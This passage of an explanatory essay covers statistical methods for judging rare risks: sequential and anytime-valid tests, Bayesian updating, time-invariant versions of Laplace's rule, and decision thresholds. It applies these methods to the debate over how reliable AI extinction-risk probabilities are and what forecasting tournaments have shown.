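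On average, the test takes about 3.1 years if the lower rate is true and 3.4 if the higher one is, compared with six for the fixed-length test. For the two forecasters who expect one incident a decade and two incidents a decade, respectively, the averages are about 45 and 54 years instead of 91. The test can take much longer than average if the record stays between the boundaries.

Stopping early also distorts the estimated rate. The record in the table averages 1.7 incidents a year, but the test stopped just after a run of incidents, so the true rate is probably lower. Clustering is a bigger problem, because if one fault caused three incidents in the first week, they would add 3.3 to the score and end the test at once.

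Wald's test needs a specific rival rate, but researchers monitoring drugs and vaccines often want to detect an increase of any size. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) describes a variant called MaxSPRT, which compares the null rate with whichever higher rate best fits the data so far. Choosing the rate to fit the data favors the rival hypothesis, so analysts use a stricter cutoff. They calculate it before monitoring begins, from the number of looks they plan and the amount of data they expect at each.

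### Tests that allow stopping at any time

A tester can limit false alarms even without knowing when observation will end. Ramdas and colleagues explain the idea as a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the null model at odds that are fair if the model is true. If the gambler has one specific alternative in mind, the best bet makes their wealth equal to the likelihood ratio of that alternative to the null model. If the null model is true, no strategy can raise average wealth above $1, so the probability of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. Otherwise, the gambler could stop at $20 each time and come out ahead on average.

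Under this bound, known as Ville's inequality, a tester who rejects the null model only when the likelihood ratio reaches 20 can check the ratio every day, and stop or continue for any reason, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. The record in the table had a ratio of 19.9, just too low to reject the null model.

Being free to stop at any time makes the test take longer. In the once-or-twice-a-decade example, reaching a ratio of 20 takes about 84 years on average if the higher rate is true, 30 years longer than Wald's test. If the lower rate is true, the test will probably never end, because it has no boundary for accepting that rate.

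Not knowing the rival rate costs more. Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, wanted to detect quickly whether a software change had increased crash reports or support calls. They average the likelihood ratio over many possible rates instead of choosing one. In the simplest version of their formula, the evidence after n events, when the null model expected L, is

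n! × e^L / (1 + L)^(n+1)

For six incidents in 3.6 years, L is 1.8 and the evidence is 3.2, far short of 20. If the tester had fixed the 3.6-year date in advance, the same six incidents would have had a P value of 1%. But the average keeps growing if the true rate stays above the null, so a test that runs long enough will eventually detect any lasting increase.

### Updating beliefs on almost no data

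A decision-maker may need a current estimate instead of a verdict. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the data by the likelihood ratio to give the odds afterwards. For forecasts of one and two incidents a decade, the table gives the resulting probability of the lower rate for three starting beliefs:

| Probability of the lower rate at the start | No incidents in ten years | One incident | Two incidents |
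|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 13% | 7% |
| 50% | 73% | 58% | 40% |
| 90% | 96% | 92% | 86% |

If the two rates start out equally likely, observing one incident in ten years raises the probability of the lower rate to only 58%. In every column, the starting belief affects the result much more than the data does.

The people in the first and last rows disagree less about what will happen than about which rate is right. After ten years without an incident, those in the first row put the chance of one in the next decade at 81% and those in the last put it at 64%, and some decisions would be the same at either probability.

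### Laplace's rule and its limits

When nobody has proposed any rates, a traditional answer is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the probability of success on the next trial as (S + 1)/(N + 2) after S successes in N trials. But time has no natural division into trials, and the estimate depends on the length we choose. After a decade without an event, the rule gives a 33% chance of an event in the next decade if each trial is a decade, and 48% if each trial is a year.

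Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, remove this dependence. After S events in T years, their rule gives each possible rate λ a weight proportional to λ^S × e^(−λT). The probability of t more quiet years is e^(−λt) at any given rate, and averaging it over those weights gives

(1 + t/T)^(−(S+1))

Ten years without an event therefore imply a 50% chance of at least one event in the next ten, and one event in ten years raises this to 75%. If the analyst started the observation period at the first event, that event was certain to be in the record, so the exponent becomes −S. One event followed by ten years without another would then imply a 50% chance.

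Sevilla and Erdil used the rule to forecast the chance of another earthquake of magnitude 8 or above in Chile between 2022 and the start of 2030. They got 52% using only the latest earthquake, 62% using the last three, and 56% using the last 14, which went back to 1906. The ordinary rule applied to months would have given 76% with three earthquakes.

They warn that their version still works poorly when the record is short and there is reason to expect a long wait. Their version behaves as if one event had already happened. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) illustrates the same problem with the ordinary rule. When researchers founded the field of AI in 1956, the rule would have put their chance of building human-level AI at 50% in the first year and 91% within ten.

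Tom Davidson's alternative, which Epoch AI's article explains, starts with an estimate based on how often comparable technologies succeeded. The analyst chooses how much weight to give that estimate against new evidence. An initial chance of 1 in 100 a year falls to 1 in 200 after a hundred years without success if the estimate gets little weight, but only to 1 in 110 if it gets ten times as much. The result depends heavily on which technologies the analyst considers comparable.

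For AI incidents, the forecast depends heavily on whether we measure time or exposure. After four years without an incident, the time-invariant rule gives a 20% chance of one in the next year. But if use doubles every year, the next year will contain as much use as all previous years combined, and the same rule applied to use gives 50%.

### When a warning has failed

People often dismiss a warning because earlier ones did not come true. Scott Alexander objects to this in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, on Astral Codex Ten. He imagines a doctor who warns that an experimental drug may be unsafe at 100 mg, then at 250 mg, then at 500 mg. The patient takes each dose without harm, stops listening, and dies at 1,000 mg.

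His numerical example concerns the risk that sending Ukraine a new type of weapon would provoke Russia to use a nuclear one. Suppose that risk is 2% for each new type under one theory and zero under another, and both theories seem equally likely. Under the first theory, the chance of sending three new types without a nuclear attack is 0.98³, or 94%, so that outcome lowers the theory's probability only from 50% to 48.5%. Lowering it to 5% would take about 146 new types without an attack.

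Alexander applies the argument to AI. Earlier, smaller models turned out to be safe after warnings that they might not be, as some people point out. That is weak evidence about the next model if the warnings meant a small chance of danger at each step.

This defence works only for people who gave a low probability at the time. If two forecasters start with equal credibility, and one gives a 98% chance of disaster while the other gives zero, a single non-event should cut the first forecaster's credibility from 50% to 2%. Someone who warns without giving a number can always avoid this loss by claiming to have meant 2%. Alexander also limits the argument to risks that grow with each step, such as the risk from a rising dose. When the risk stays constant, he thinks a long run of false alarms should return people to their original estimate.

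### The dispute over untestable probabilities

Forecasters have little evidence for updating a probability of human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on such estimates. They say that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and that a probability is only as reliable as the method used to produce it.

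A forecaster could try three methods to estimate the probability of extinction by AI. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers, but no past events are similar to extinction by AI. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones because they understand the physics, but nobody has such a theory for AI. The remaining method is subjective judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

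They argue that track records cannot show who is right, because exaggerating very small risks barely worsens a forecaster's score. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. If the events' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would have the better logarithmic score.

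Narayanan and Kapoor also see reasons why the estimates could be too high. People who believe AI is immensely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for a wrong forecast of zero, so an unsure forecaster has reason to err upwards. Multiplying even a 1% risk by billions of lives makes almost any restriction look justified. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons why the estimates could be too low because they think the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions.

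The figure of a hundred million overstates the difficulty of testing these forecasts, because it comes from giving the two forecasters different events, nearly all of them common. About 110,000 questions would be enough if both forecasters answered the same ones, and roughly 1,100 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. Gross exaggeration of small risks can in principle be detected with even fewer. If someone gives 1% to 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, which is enough to reject the 1% by the rule of three. A stronger objection is that skill at forecasting hundreds of other rare events may not carry over to extinction by AI.

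The most basic reply is that a government cannot avoid the question, because leaving AI unrestricted is also a decision. That decision makes sense only if the risk is low enough or restrictions would not reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, asks by how much. It argues that everyone has an implicit model of the future, and that using numbers instead of words such as "negligible" would reveal it.

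The response imagines two people, one who puts the risk of human extinction from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. The first gives a 1% chance that AI will enable a cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would move to one in a thousand if it happened. The second gives the attack an 80% chance and would move to 10.2%. The first person's numbers contain a mistake that words would have hidden. A 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's stated estimate.

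The power-grid example also leads to the other main reply, that forecasters can be scored on earlier events. *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposed tournaments that hold people accountable for short-term accuracy while informing long-term debates. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones if the outcomes are clearly defined, so the remaining disagreement is about how much success in forecasting milestones supports a forecaster's estimates of extinction risk.

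In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests reporting ignorance separately. If three faces of a die are visible, one with a star and two blank, then between one and four of its six faces have stars. Lohn calls 1/6 the Belief and 4/6 the Plausibility of rolling a star, whereas someone asked for a single probability might say 1/3. A 25% estimate of AI catastrophe could come from someone with strong evidence on both sides or from someone with almost none. Policymakers should know which, but a wide gap between Belief and Plausibility doesn't determine what they should do.

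### What short-run accuracy has shown so far

The tournament that produced those extinction estimates is the best available test of whether early results distinguish the two camps. It had 169 participants and 172 questions, 38 of which have been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports near-zero correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks, none statistically significant.

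On AI alone, the experts did better. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH benchmark score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU benchmark score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY benchmark score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the four ratios gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' forecasts of AI progress. But all four outcomes reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. If they amount to one independent observation, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1. Either ratio applies only to forecasts of how fast AI improves, and the groups also disagree about how dangerous capable AI would be.

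Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on hydrogen costs and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change.

The lack of correlation is weak evidence, because 38 questions measure each person's skill imprecisely. If half the variation in accuracy scores were luck, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.2. The next questions resolve in 2030, but they may not settle much either. In a later project, the institute asked concerned and sceptical participants to find short-term questions that would change their minds about AI catastrophe. The participants expected one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

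### Choosing error rates when a decision cannot wait

The usual 5% false-alarm rate takes no account of what the errors cost. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Acting on a false alarm costs F, and failing to act on a real danger costs M. Acting has the lower expected cost when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a danger is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, a decision-maker should take precautions whenever the probability of danger exceeds 4.8%. If rates of one and two incidents a decade are equally likely at the start, ten years without an incident lower the probability of the higher rate to 27%, so precautions against it would still be worthwhile. That probability would fall below 4.8% only after 30 years without an incident.

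The same reasoning sets the cutoff for a test. Suppose the two forecasts are equally credible and a decision is due after five years:

| Cost of a missed danger | Best rule | False-alarm rate | Chance of missing the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the cost of a false alarm | Act even with no incidents | 100% | 0% |
| Equal to it | Act after one incident | 39% | 37% |
| A quarter of it | Act after three incidents | 1.4% | 92% |

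The conventional 5% limit also requires three incidents. With these starting beliefs, three is the best cutoff only if a false alarm is between 2.4 and 4.9 times as bad as a missed danger. Someone who insists on conventional significance before acting against a serious risk is assuming that a false alarm is worse than a missed danger, when most people would say the opposite.

The harm from a mistake also depends on the action taken. A false alarm that leads to a few weeks' pause does less harm than one that leads to a permanent ban, so the pause needs less evidence. Researching a false alarm often does even less harm. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent investigation and precautions.

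Taken too far, this reasoning becomes the Pascal's wager that Narayanan and Kapoor warn against. If M is infinite, any probability above zero justifies any precaution, even one that might cause a disaster. A decision-maker therefore has to count only the harm that an action would prevent. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk of AI extinction. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it is worth up to 0.038% of the value the decision-maker puts on avoiding extinction. At the experts' 3%, it is worth up to 0.3%. Both groups should support the measure if it costs less than 0.038% of that value and oppose it if it costs more than 0.3%, so their disagreement about the probability matters only if the cost is between the two.
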